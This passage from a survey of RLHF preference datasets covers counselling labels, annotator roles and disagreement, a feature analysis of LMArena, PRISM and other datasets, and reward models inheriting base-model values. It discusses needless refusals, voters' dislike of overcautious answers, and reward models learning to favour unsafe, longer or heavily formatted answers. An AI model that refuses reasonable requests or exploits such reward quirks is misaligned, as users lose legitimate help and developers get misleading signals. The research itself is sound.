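The order of the responses mattered far more. Swapping them reversed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha included the pairs with inconsistent verdicts, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero.

### Counselling replies and the therapists who checked them

GPT-4o labelled PsyCoPref, a preference dataset for counselling, although the name suggests that therapists did. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, followed much the same procedure as UltraFeedback but used criteria from counselling. They collected 26,483 messages from people describing their problems, had four models from a pool of 20 reply to each as a therapist would, and asked GPT-4o to score every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles.

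The research team's experts in social work and psychiatry helped write the principles. Four of the principles would suit many chatbots: empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three, which come from counselling theory, are that a reply should help clients explore their thoughts, support their confidence in making their own decisions, and suit how ready they are to change. A reply with a sensible ten-step plan might therefore score badly if the client hasn't yet decided to change.

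The researchers averaged the seven scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least one point. This left 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing, and removed the pairs on which therapists would be most likely to disagree.

Two psychotherapists then judged 200 of the remaining pairs. They agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One matched GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170. If they had to pick one reply from each pair, both must have rejected GPT-4o's choice on ten pairs. The labels therefore seem fairly reliable for clear cases. The therapists' 87% isn't comparable with the 50% agreement between MultiPref's experts, who could declare ties and also judged responses of similar quality.

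The PsyCoPref team tested how well general reward models predicted GPT-4o's labels and compared them with models trained on PsyCoPref.

| Reward model | Preference data | Accuracy on PsyCoPref's test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | General | 57.9% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | General | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer2 (general) | 81.7% |
| Nemotron, Llama 3.1 70B | General | 87.3% |
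| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer2 and PsyCoPref | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PsyCoPref | 97.8% |

Reward models trained on general preference data can differ widely in how accurately they judge counselling. Two of them, both built on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, differed in accuracy by 24 points. Their developers used different data and training settings, so either could explain the gap. Adding PsyCoPref to HelpSteer2 raised the 8B model's score on the original RewardBench from 86.6% to 87.2%, so the specialised data didn't reduce general performance.

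The 97.8% accuracy shows that a reward model can learn GPT-4o's scoring, which isn't quite the same as learning what therapists prefer. The two therapists matched GPT-4o's labels only 88.5% of the time on average. The reward model's test was probably easier, because each test pair contrasted the best and worst of four replies, while the therapists saw a random sample of pairs. But a reward model that reproduced GPT-4o's labels perfectly would still contradict both therapists on the ten pairs where they rejected GPT-4o's choice.

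The same problem affects the results for trained chatbots. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on replies ranked by the PsyCoPref reward model, its replies beat GPT-4o's 87% of the time, up from 29%. GPT-4o was again the judge, using the same seven principles. When the researchers told the model to keep its replies about as long as GPT-4o's, the win rate fell to 77%, so some of its advantage probably came from length. Clients didn't judge any of these replies, so the results can't show whether clients would have found them helpful.

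### Votes from programmers at work

*Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,604 votes on ten models from people while they were using a coding assistant, instead of hiring professionals to judge prepared examples. Programmers voting on suggestions for their own code know things that a hired expert would have to guess, such as what the rest of the project looks like and what the next line is meant to do. But they may not know whether a suggestion will cause a bug later, so their votes are better evidence of immediate usefulness than of correctness.

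The resulting ranking differed from rankings based on fixed coding tests and on votes about chatbot conversations. The models are out of date, but the disagreement is still useful evidence that general votes can't replace votes from people doing a particular job. *Copilot Arena* attributes the difference to the tasks, since completing code in a real project is unlike answering a question about code in a chat. The difference doesn't show that programmers have different preferences from other people, because many of the people who vote on coding answers in LMArena may well be programmers too.

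To separate the two explanations, outsiders would have to judge the same suggestions, which would be difficult with private code. Their votes would also lack some of the value of the programmers' own, because an outsider can't know everything the programmer was trying to do.

### When to choose experts and when to choose a representative group

Whether a developer should recruit experts depends on why the annotators' opinions count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

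Under extension, annotators apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers don't have time to decide. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. He thinks companies are entitled to choose their product's style, so they can hire people who understand what they want and overrule any label they disagree with. InstructGPT's screening of annotators for agreement with the researchers fits this role.

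When annotations serve as evidence, annotators help developers find something out. To find out whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medication, developers should hire people who are likely to know, and developers should change their minds when those people disagree with them. Annotations can also be evidence of what a community thinks, such as whether people find it offensive for a chatbot to repeat offensive words from popular songs, and for that a representative sample is usually better than a panel of experts.

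Under the authority model, annotators have a right to influence the decision because of whom they represent, even if they know no more than the developers. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. The annotators should be a random or representative group, and the developers must have agreed to be bound by their decisions. His example is whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks the public should help decide whether the chatbot gives it. Many people would object to putting a settled fact to a vote, so a better example may be how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

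Expertise matters most for factual questions, though a large enough group can sometimes make up for a lack of it. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and an ordinary annotator 65%. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of seven ordinary annotators is also right 80% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each one's accuracy to 45%, the majority of seven is right only 39% of the time, and adding more people makes it worse. Experts are therefore worth paying for where ordinary people are likely to share the same mistake, as with drug interactions or tax law.

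Coyne's distinction also affects how developers should check the labels. If two doctors disagree about a dose, at least one has probably made a mistake or lacks some information, so agreement is a useful measure of quality. But when two people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, both labels may accurately reflect what people think. In that case, removing annotators who often disagree with the majority would make the dataset more consistent but less accurate.

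Many real judgements mix these roles. Whether a counselling reply could harm someone is partly a factual question, and therapists have relevant training. But Coyne also points out that people can often foresee harms in their own situation that outsiders miss, which is a reason to ask people who have had counselling too. How directive a chatbot should be with a client who wants to make their own decisions is partly a question of values that a psychology degree doesn't settle.

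Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, from different annotators where necessary. MultiPref has separate choices for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer could try a version of this by giving the experts' labels more weight on truthfulness than on the other two. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give truthfulness relative to helpfulness. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that any single overall label already contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it.

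### Experts' disagreements and tastes

One objection to relying on experts is that they also disagree, and that their labels partly reflect their own tastes. MultiPref offers some support for this, since its experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied why MultiPref's annotators disagree, but did not separate experts from crowdworkers. Annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of the pairs, after excluding cases where nobody had a strong preference.

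They read a sample of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38%, formatting in 20%, and an unclear prompt in 20%. Factual or other errors were a factor in only 14%. A graduate degree might help someone notice an error, but it doesn't make their preference for short answers or bullet points more correct. Most of the disagreement among MultiPref's annotators therefore seems to be about things outside the experts' fields.

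Expertise could even make someone a worse judge of helpfulness. One MultiPref user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. The two responses assumed different levels of knowledge about quantum mechanics. A physicist might prefer the more technical one for its precision, while the person who asked might have found the simpler one more useful. Physicists could check both answers for mistakes and leave the choice between two correct explanations to people who don't know physics.

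But some disagreements between experts are about their field, and better instructions won't remove them. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) describes two experts in clinical psychology comparing replies from two counselling chatbots. In one case, both rejected a reply because it rushed and overwhelmed the client, but in another they made opposite choices. One preferred a reply that guided the client gradually instead of giving an answer too early. The other worried that this reply could blur the boundary between client and therapist, given how little context there was. Both gave professional reasons, so a third expert's vote would produce a label without showing that either was wrong.

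Reward models usually fail to capture disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Language models acting as judges had the same problem. One picked a winner in 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs with a clear favourite.

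A model trained with a form of distributional preference learning that takes into account how many annotators chose each option rated a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than one that was not strongly disputed 61.5% of the time. A standard model trained on majority labels did so 45.8% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The two models were equally accurate at predicting individual annotators' choices. The new model is still far from reliable at identifying disputed pairs, but it could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more experts.

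## Seven datasets compared feature by feature

The *Diverging Preferences* team read a sample of pairs to find out how often length and formatting divide annotators. This is slow, and readers mostly notice the features they already expect to matter. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find such features automatically and used it to compare seven preference datasets. These include HH-RLHF, LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment and the preference mixture for Tulu 3, an open family of chatbots.

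The other two datasets are new here. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2025) built the Reddit data, *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*, from comments on question-and-answer forums, using readers' up- and down-votes as preferences, so people both wrote and judged the responses. An expanded version, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset of human preferences between model responses. The version in this comparison merges judgements on several qualities into a single choice.

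Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. They also removed all non-English prompts, which excluded most of Community Alignment.

### From response pairs to features

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in this case, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The researchers embedded both responses in each pair and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a few parts:

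e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

Here e(A) and e(B) are the embeddings of the two responses. Each d is a direction the network learned from the dataset, such as one that separates responses with lists from responses without them. Each z measures how much the two responses differ along that direction, and is positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B does. For a typical pair, the network sets all but about four of the 32 z values to zero. Without this limit, every pair would be a blend of all 32 directions, and the directions would be hard to describe in words.

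Next, GPT-5 read five pairs with large values of a feature and described how the two responses differed. It did this five times per feature, using different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, tested each description on 300 other pairs by marking which response fitted it better. The researchers kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if even that correlation wasn't statistically significant. The number of features left ranged from 16 for PKU-SafeRLHF to 31 for Community Alignment. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so some descriptions may only loosely describe what the network detected.

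Finally, the researchers fitted a regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

The term ℓ is the difference in word count. Annotators often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, a feature such as "gives detailed examples" would get credit for length.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate. This is how often response A wins when it has more of the feature than response B, minus how often A wins when B has more, with length held constant. On LMArena, the change for refusals is −31 points, which means that the refusing response wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response 65.5%. It does not mean that refusing lowers a response's chances from 50% to 19%.

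### How much the features explain

To check that the features matter, the researchers used them to predict annotators' choices and compared the results with those of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to one in which B won, which is 0.5 for guessing. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so a handful of describable differences accounts for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

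That share was 93% for LMArena and 77% for PRISM, but only 30% for HH-RLHF. Most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF is therefore missing from the feature list, which is a reason to be careful with that list. This may be partly because the embeddings cover only the responses, while the prompt can determine whether, for example, a clarifying question is useful or annoying. When the researchers let a predictor based on full embeddings combine prompts and responses, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, still well below the reward model's 0.789.

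The written explanations in Community Alignment were used as another check. GPT-5 judged that the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's active features in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The high rate for random features suggests that GPT-5 matched generously, but active features still matched much more often. Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the most predictive features. By majority, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

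An alternative method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), asks a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices in individual preference pairs. Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from each method on each of five datasets. Their own method produced 43 features that significantly predicted the labels, and Inverse Constitutional AI produced 28. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI tended to be broad, such as answering the question with specifics, and none captured LMArena's votes against refusals. But 21 of them still predicted choices when the researchers put both sets into one regression, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

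### What PRISM and Community Alignment can measure

Finding and describing the features doesn't require any labels, so a developer can generate candidate responses, check which preferences could be measured with them, and change them before paying annotators.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but the responses within each dataset vary in different ways. In PRISM, many of the features concern whether the model engages with the prompt. For instance, in one response the model gives substantive information about abortion, while in another it declines to express an opinion or mentions that it is an AI. In Community Alignment, the model nearly always engages, and the responses differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget options, practical steps or a change of mindset, and old traditions or new technology.

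Movva and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how the two projects generated responses. PRISM's 21 models had different rules about sensitive topics, while Community Alignment's responses all came from one model and so share a style and a refusal policy. That seems right, although the projects also used models from different periods. So PRISM is the better source for learning when people want a chatbot to decline, and Community Alignment is better for learning what kind of advice they want.

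These lists are short by design, so a feature's absence from them is weak evidence that a dataset can't measure it. Raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct ones the method found in Community Alignment from 24 to 72.

### Preferences that conflict

Annotators in most of the datasets preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Their preferences on tone and safety were often opposite from one dataset to another. The table's last column converts each change into the win rate of the response with more of the feature.

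| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 33% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 54.5% |

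These features come from separate networks, so similar descriptions may refer to different things. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers had GPT-5 mini look for the same 12 broad features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Preferences still conflicted across datasets. Informality and jokes helped a response on Reddit and hurt it in PRISM and HH-RLHF. An informal tone also helped in LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any of the 12 features. A critical stance that stressed harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

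The prompts, responses and people all differ between Reddit and PRISM, so their different results for jokes can't be attributed to people's tastes alone. PRISM encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to be unwelcome. The jokes on Reddit were written by people who thought them worth posting, while PRISM's were written by chatbots. Reddit's voters are also mostly reading answers to somebody else's question, so they may care more about being entertained than the person who asked would.

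The conflict over refusals could arise even if the same people labelled both datasets. Visitors to LMArena who ask for something rude want to get it, and nobody tells them to consider safety. Anthropic's workers had to pick out the more harmful response. The same person could therefore vote against a refusal on LMArena and label it as less harmful for Anthropic without changing their mind.

Even within one dataset, the results are associations. Movva and colleagues state that they can't be sure the features cause annotators' choices, and their regressions adjust only for length. Headings, lists and bold text are associated with a 19-point higher win rate on LMArena. If better models also format their answers more heavily, some of that gain comes from the quality of the answers. A reward model trained on the votes may still learn to reward formatting, because it learns from whatever predicts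 the label.

Effect sizes aren't strictly comparable between datasets. For Reddit, the researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. For PRISM, they compared only the highest- and lowest-rated of four responses. LMArena's votes include many close calls, which would tend to make its effects look smaller.

### Relabelling a thousand votes

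Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned from LMArena. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the feature appeared and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the top 1,000, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the edited votes and tested it on RewardBench 2.

Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The model trained on the original votes did much worse than chance, which suggests that it had learned to favour unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The two LMArena releases in the study had roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so the edit affected a small part of the data.

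This is stronger evidence than the regressions, because the researchers changed the labels and kept the prompts and responses fixed. It shows that a small set of labels on one subject can determine what a reward model learns about that subject. The elaborate method may not have been necessary, since a simple search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might have found many of the same pairs, and the researchers don't report that comparison. They also give only one safety score, so it's unclear whether the edited model began to favour refusing harmless requests.

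Needless refusals are a concern because the feature covers more than its name suggests. It was active in 16% of LMArena's pairs, but a language model that searched for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. At least 45% of the pairs with an active feature therefore contained no explicit refusal, and some may have involved only a cautious or evasive answer. The researchers confirmed that the feature's largest values corresponded to proper refusals of toxic requests, so it makes sense to edit only the pairs at the top of the list. Editing much further down could overrule people who had voted against an overcautious answer to a reasonable question.

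Dislike of being refused doesn't explain all of LMArena's votes against refusals. Responses that avoided sexual descriptions had a win rate 14 points lower, and this hardly changed when the researchers left out every pair with an explicit refusal. But a separate feature for producing explicit content instead of refusing was associated with an increase of only one point, so LMArena's visitors don't reward every unsafe answer equally.

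Swapping the labels also replaces visitors' preferences with the researchers' own. That is easy to defend for the worst examples, such as one involving sexual content about an animal. But a developer who swapped labels on political answers would be deciding a contested question while still describing the dataset as human feedback.

The same 1,000 swaps changed LMArena's rankings of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, which would raise its expected win rate against a previously equal rival from 50% to about 66%. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Models that refuse more often may therefore have ranked lower partly because they refused requests that most developers would want them to refuse.

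### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine several preference datasets to cover more subjects. If the datasets conflict, their proportions can determine which preference the reward model learns, as the proportions of annotator groups did in the formality example. Suppose refusals of violent requests win in 34.5% of LMArena's pairs and 57% of HH-RLHF's. With equal numbers of such pairs, the pooled rate is about 46%, and the model learns to slightly prefer helping. HH-RLHF would have to supply at least 69% of the pairs to reverse this. A developer who doubled the amount of LMArena data to improve the chatbot's style could accidentally make it less safe.

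The reward model may not simply average these preferences, because its input includes the prompt. LMArena's visitors and Anthropic's crowdworkers probably phrase harmful requests differently. The model could learn to reward help for requests that resemble LMArena's and refusals for those that resemble HH-RLHF's, which would make a chatbot's safety depend on how a request is worded. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences might cancel out or affect a chatbot in unexpected ways, but they didn't test this by training models on mixtures.

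Developers can use only the parts of a dataset that suit their purpose. For example, they could keep LMArena's votes on style, drop or relabel the pairs where one response properly refuses, and rely on PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. The feature lists make this selection practical, but developers still have to decide which dataset to follow when they conflict.

### When irrelevance looks like a value

Responses in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Movva and colleagues doubt that this is because the annotators were indifferent to the environment, partly because 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. That is weak evidence, since many centrists care little about the environment, but the examples are more convincing.

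One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The rejected response said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Another user, a beginner, asked for help building a website, and the rejected response recommended a host that used renewable energy. Even a committed environmentalist could easily have rejected both responses, because neither user had asked about the environment.

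Community Alignment's way of generating responses probably contributed to this. When a model has to give several answers with diverse values to a question about clothes, one of them may be about the environment whether or not that helps. Other value-laden features show a similar pattern. Cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details were associated with a win rate 25 points lower, while concrete suggestions that didn't turn into ethical or social critique were associated with a win rate 36 points higher. Generating responses this way makes more values measurable, but it can also make those values look unpopular by introducing them where they don't belong.

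The average is consistent with both explanations. Suppose sustainability is off-topic in 90% of these pairs and lowers the win rate by 40 points there, but is relevant in the other 10% and raises it by 20 points. The overall change is still −34 points (0.9 × −40 + 0.1 × 20). A reward model that learned only the average would penalise environmental advice even when someone asked how to reduce their household's emissions. Developers could check for this by estimating the effect separately for prompts about the environment, adding more such prompts if there were too few.

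### Preferences that vary between annotators

Community Alignment links each choice to an annotator, so the researchers could also estimate how much people's preferences differ. They gave each annotator a separate coefficient for every feature and assumed each feature's coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. A large τ means the feature's effect on choices varies widely from person to person.

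Annotators differed by far the most in whether they preferred lists or paragraphs. For paragraphs, β was −0.37 and τ was 0.42, while no other feature had a τ above 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but the model implies that 18% preferred paragraphs. The same calculation for sustainability (β = −0.28, τ = 0.22) implies that about 10% tended to choose the response that emphasised it.

Annotators can differ on whether they like a feature even when its τ is small. Outdoor activities had one of the smallest, at 0.07, but their β was only −0.02, so about 39% of annotators would lean towards responses that mention them, though rarely enough to affect a choice. The τ estimates seem fairly stable. When the researchers split the annotators into two random halves, the two halves' rankings of the features by τ had a correlation of 0.77.

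Movva and colleagues suggest using such results to personalise chatbots selectively. A developer could give people paragraphs if they like them without also giving them answers that match their politics. Formatting is safe to personalise, but it explains only a little of the variation in people's choices. When the researchers learned individual preferences for lists or paragraphs from up to 16 conversations per person, the AUC rose by at most 1.1%.

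They also tested whether the features' effects differed between demographic groups. The table lists all 17 differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

| Attribute | Features whose effect differed | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Paragraphs or lists | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gender | Paragraphs or lists; well-being and relaxation | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Education | Paragraphs or lists; practical suggestions or ethical critique; cultural and spiritual reflections; technology | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
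| Country | Prose or a template for drafted text; traditional and cautious choices; gradual preparation; sustainability; technology | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Politics | Cultural and spiritual reflections; sustainability; community; technology; food | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

Irrelevance may explain why the average annotator disliked these responses, but the political difference over sustainability suggests that people's values explain some of the variation around that average.

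However, the researchers report only p-values, not which group preferred what or by how much. In a dataset this large, even a small difference can have a very small p-value. With 10,000 pairs in each of two groups, a three-percentage-point gap in win rate would have a p-value of about 0.00002. So the significant result for traditional and cautious choices is compatible with the YouGov survey, in which choices barely differed between countries.

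The p-values are probably also too small. The test treats every choice as independent, although each annotator typically made dozens. If a few people with strong views about lists are in the same age group, their repeated choices can look like a difference between age groups. That risk is greatest for lists and paragraphs, where individuals differ most. The analysis also covers only English conversations, so its country results can't show how Italian or Brazilian annotators choose when reading responses in their own language.

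## Testing whether a reward model's preferences follow its data

Differences between datasets, or between groups of annotators, affect a chatbot only if the reward model learns them. It might not, because developers build it from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, and some of its preferences may come from that earlier training.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

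Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models. Six started from Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma. The team asked 54 variants of two questions, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the same question about the worst thing, and had each reward model score a long list of one-word answers. The words came from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text:

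- the Big Two, which covers agency (individual achievement, with words like "success") and communion (relationships, with words like "friends");
- the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

For the "greatest thing" questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst thing" questions, as one would expect if the scores reflect values. The gap was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with five and none for Gemma-based models.

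The moral foundations results are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Those differences may have more to do with which words a model scores highly in general than with what it treats as good.

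The ten reward models also had different training data, so this comparison alone can't show that the base model was responsible. Earlier work by several of the same researchers made a more closely matched comparison, between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

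Christian and colleagues found the same split in the base models themselves, even before any instruction tuning. To compare two language models directly, they took the probability p that Gemma gives a word as its answer and the probability q that Llama does, and computed

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The second factor is, up to a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, by the same reasoning that lets DPO work without a separate reward model. The first factor keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the list. If Gemma produces a word 40% of the time and Llama produces it 10% of the time, its score is 0.25 × log(0.25), or about −0.35. A word with a one-in-a-billion chance under both models scores almost zero, however large the ratio. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion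 parameters.

### How much preference data it takes to change this

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the standard Bradley–Terry loss. They used two general preference datasets that don't overlap. They took about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and used each saved version to score the words again.

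With Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved versions, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The models moved towards each other, with the Gemma model raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model raising its scores for communion words such as "families". With Unified Feedback, more data left a smaller gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

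Even that didn't close the gap for a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap didn't narrow at all during training on Skywork, and a gap with the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and again found a large gap between Llama and Gemma. But those developers used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

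Switching between Skywork and Unified Feedback made little difference. But both are broad mixtures that don't single out a population, so this is weak evidence about the effect of using annotators from different countries or professions. The two datasets were also never used with the same number of comparisons.

One-word answers are also an unusual test. Annotators normally compare whole responses, and few of those comparisons bear on whether love is greater than freedom. A reward model may keep its base model's ranking of such words because nothing in the labels changes it, which is different from keeping a preference that the annotators clearly contradicted. Earlier experiments by several of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several words, but those were still short.

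*RewardBench 2* (2025) had reward models rank ordinary chatbot answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. Training data also mattered. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's data did. But the base model still had an effect after accounting for the training data.

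Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, varied both the base model and the dataset, although they tested chatbots, not reward models. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model in eight combinations, using either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF as the dataset and either DPO or reinforcement learning as the method. Each model then read short scenes in which, for example, someone asks how their cake tasted and the taster privately rates it from one to five stars. The model chose the taster's reply from eight options, which were four descriptions and their negations.

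From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model put on giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. Models trained on UltraFeedback put more weight on information and less on the listener's feelings than those trained on HH-RLHF. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama, whichever dataset the two were trained on. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

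The DPO results are the better evidence here. For reinforcement learning, Murthy and colleagues used the same reward model with both datasets, and its developers had already trained it on parts of both. The preference labels could therefore affect these chatbots only earlier in training, when the models learned to imitate the preferred responses.

Base models may also keep their values because the most popular preference datasets contain little that would change them. *Value Drifts* (2025) compared the stances of preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found only minor differences. Most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style. An experimenter who used such pairs to compare two groups' values would probably find very little difference, even if the groups disagreed strongly.

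### Moving reward models between datasets

If a reward model has learned general preferences, it should predict the labels in datasets it wasn't trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with 8-billion-parameter reward models built on Llama and Qwen. Most of the paper is about weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a small one. As a baseline, the team also trained the large models on the original labels, and those results are the most useful for comparing datasets.

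The first table covers three helpfulness datasets: the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer3, for which several people graded each pair of responses. Each cell gives the Llama model's accuracy, then the Qwen model's, both averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpful) | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 72.6% / 71.3% | 67.8% / 65.4% | 71.5% / 75.2% |
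| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% / 58.4% | 79.3% / 79.2% | 73.5% / 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% / 63.0% | 71.3% / 69.7% | 77.3% / 77.4% |

Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so comparing models within a column is more informative than following one model along its row. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on HH-RLHF, a drop of 18 points. But the model trained on HH-RLHF scored only 72.6% on HH-RLHF, so training on HelpSteer3 instead lowered the score by about 12 points. Across all pairs of different training and test sets among these three datasets, the average reduction was 8.4 points.

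The harmlessness datasets were the other half of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, and RAIL, which rates responses against several criteria for responsible AI.

| Training data | Tested on HH-RLHF (harmless) | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmless) | 72.5% / 72.7% | 92.6% / 93.2% | 90.2% / 87.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% / 64.5% | 89.3% / 88.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| RAIL | 70.2% / 69.6% | 96.5% / 95.3% | 91.1% / 92.0% |

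Here switching datasets lowered performance by only 2.0 points on average, partly because models trained on either of the other two datasets predicted PKU-SafeRLHF's labels better than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Le and colleagues don't explain this strange result. Perhaps PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels are noisier than those of the other datasets, while its test pairs are easy for any model that has learned to avoid harm. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because RAIL had fewer than 8,000 training pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF had about 27,000.

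Some of the transfer may reflect response length more than harm. The preferred response was the longer one in only 43% of pairs in HH-RLHF's harmlessness half, 38% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 34% in RAIL. A reward model that always chose the shorter response would be right about 62% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF. In the helpfulness datasets, the preferred response was usually the longer one.

Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the large model's internal representations drift too far from where they started as it learns from the small model's labels. When models were trained on a source dataset and tested on a different target dataset, those trained on the small model's labels without this penalty were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on the target dataset's original labels. ANCHOR reduced this gap to 5.5 points. Ordinary training on the source dataset's original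 labels left a gap of 5.2 points, so most of the loss came from changing datasets rather than from the small model's mistakes.

The team tested models trained on one helpfulness dataset only on other helpfulness datasets, and did the same for harmlessness, so they never tested transfer from UltraFeedback to PKU-SafeRLHF, for example. They also point out that the prompts, responses and labelling rules all change together from one dataset to another. The average preferred response is 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in HH-RLHF's helpfulness half (a token is a word or part of one). A model trained on HelpSteer3 may do badly on HH-RLHF because its training data contained few such short answers, even if the two sets of annotators have the same preferences.

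### When one group supplies most of the labels

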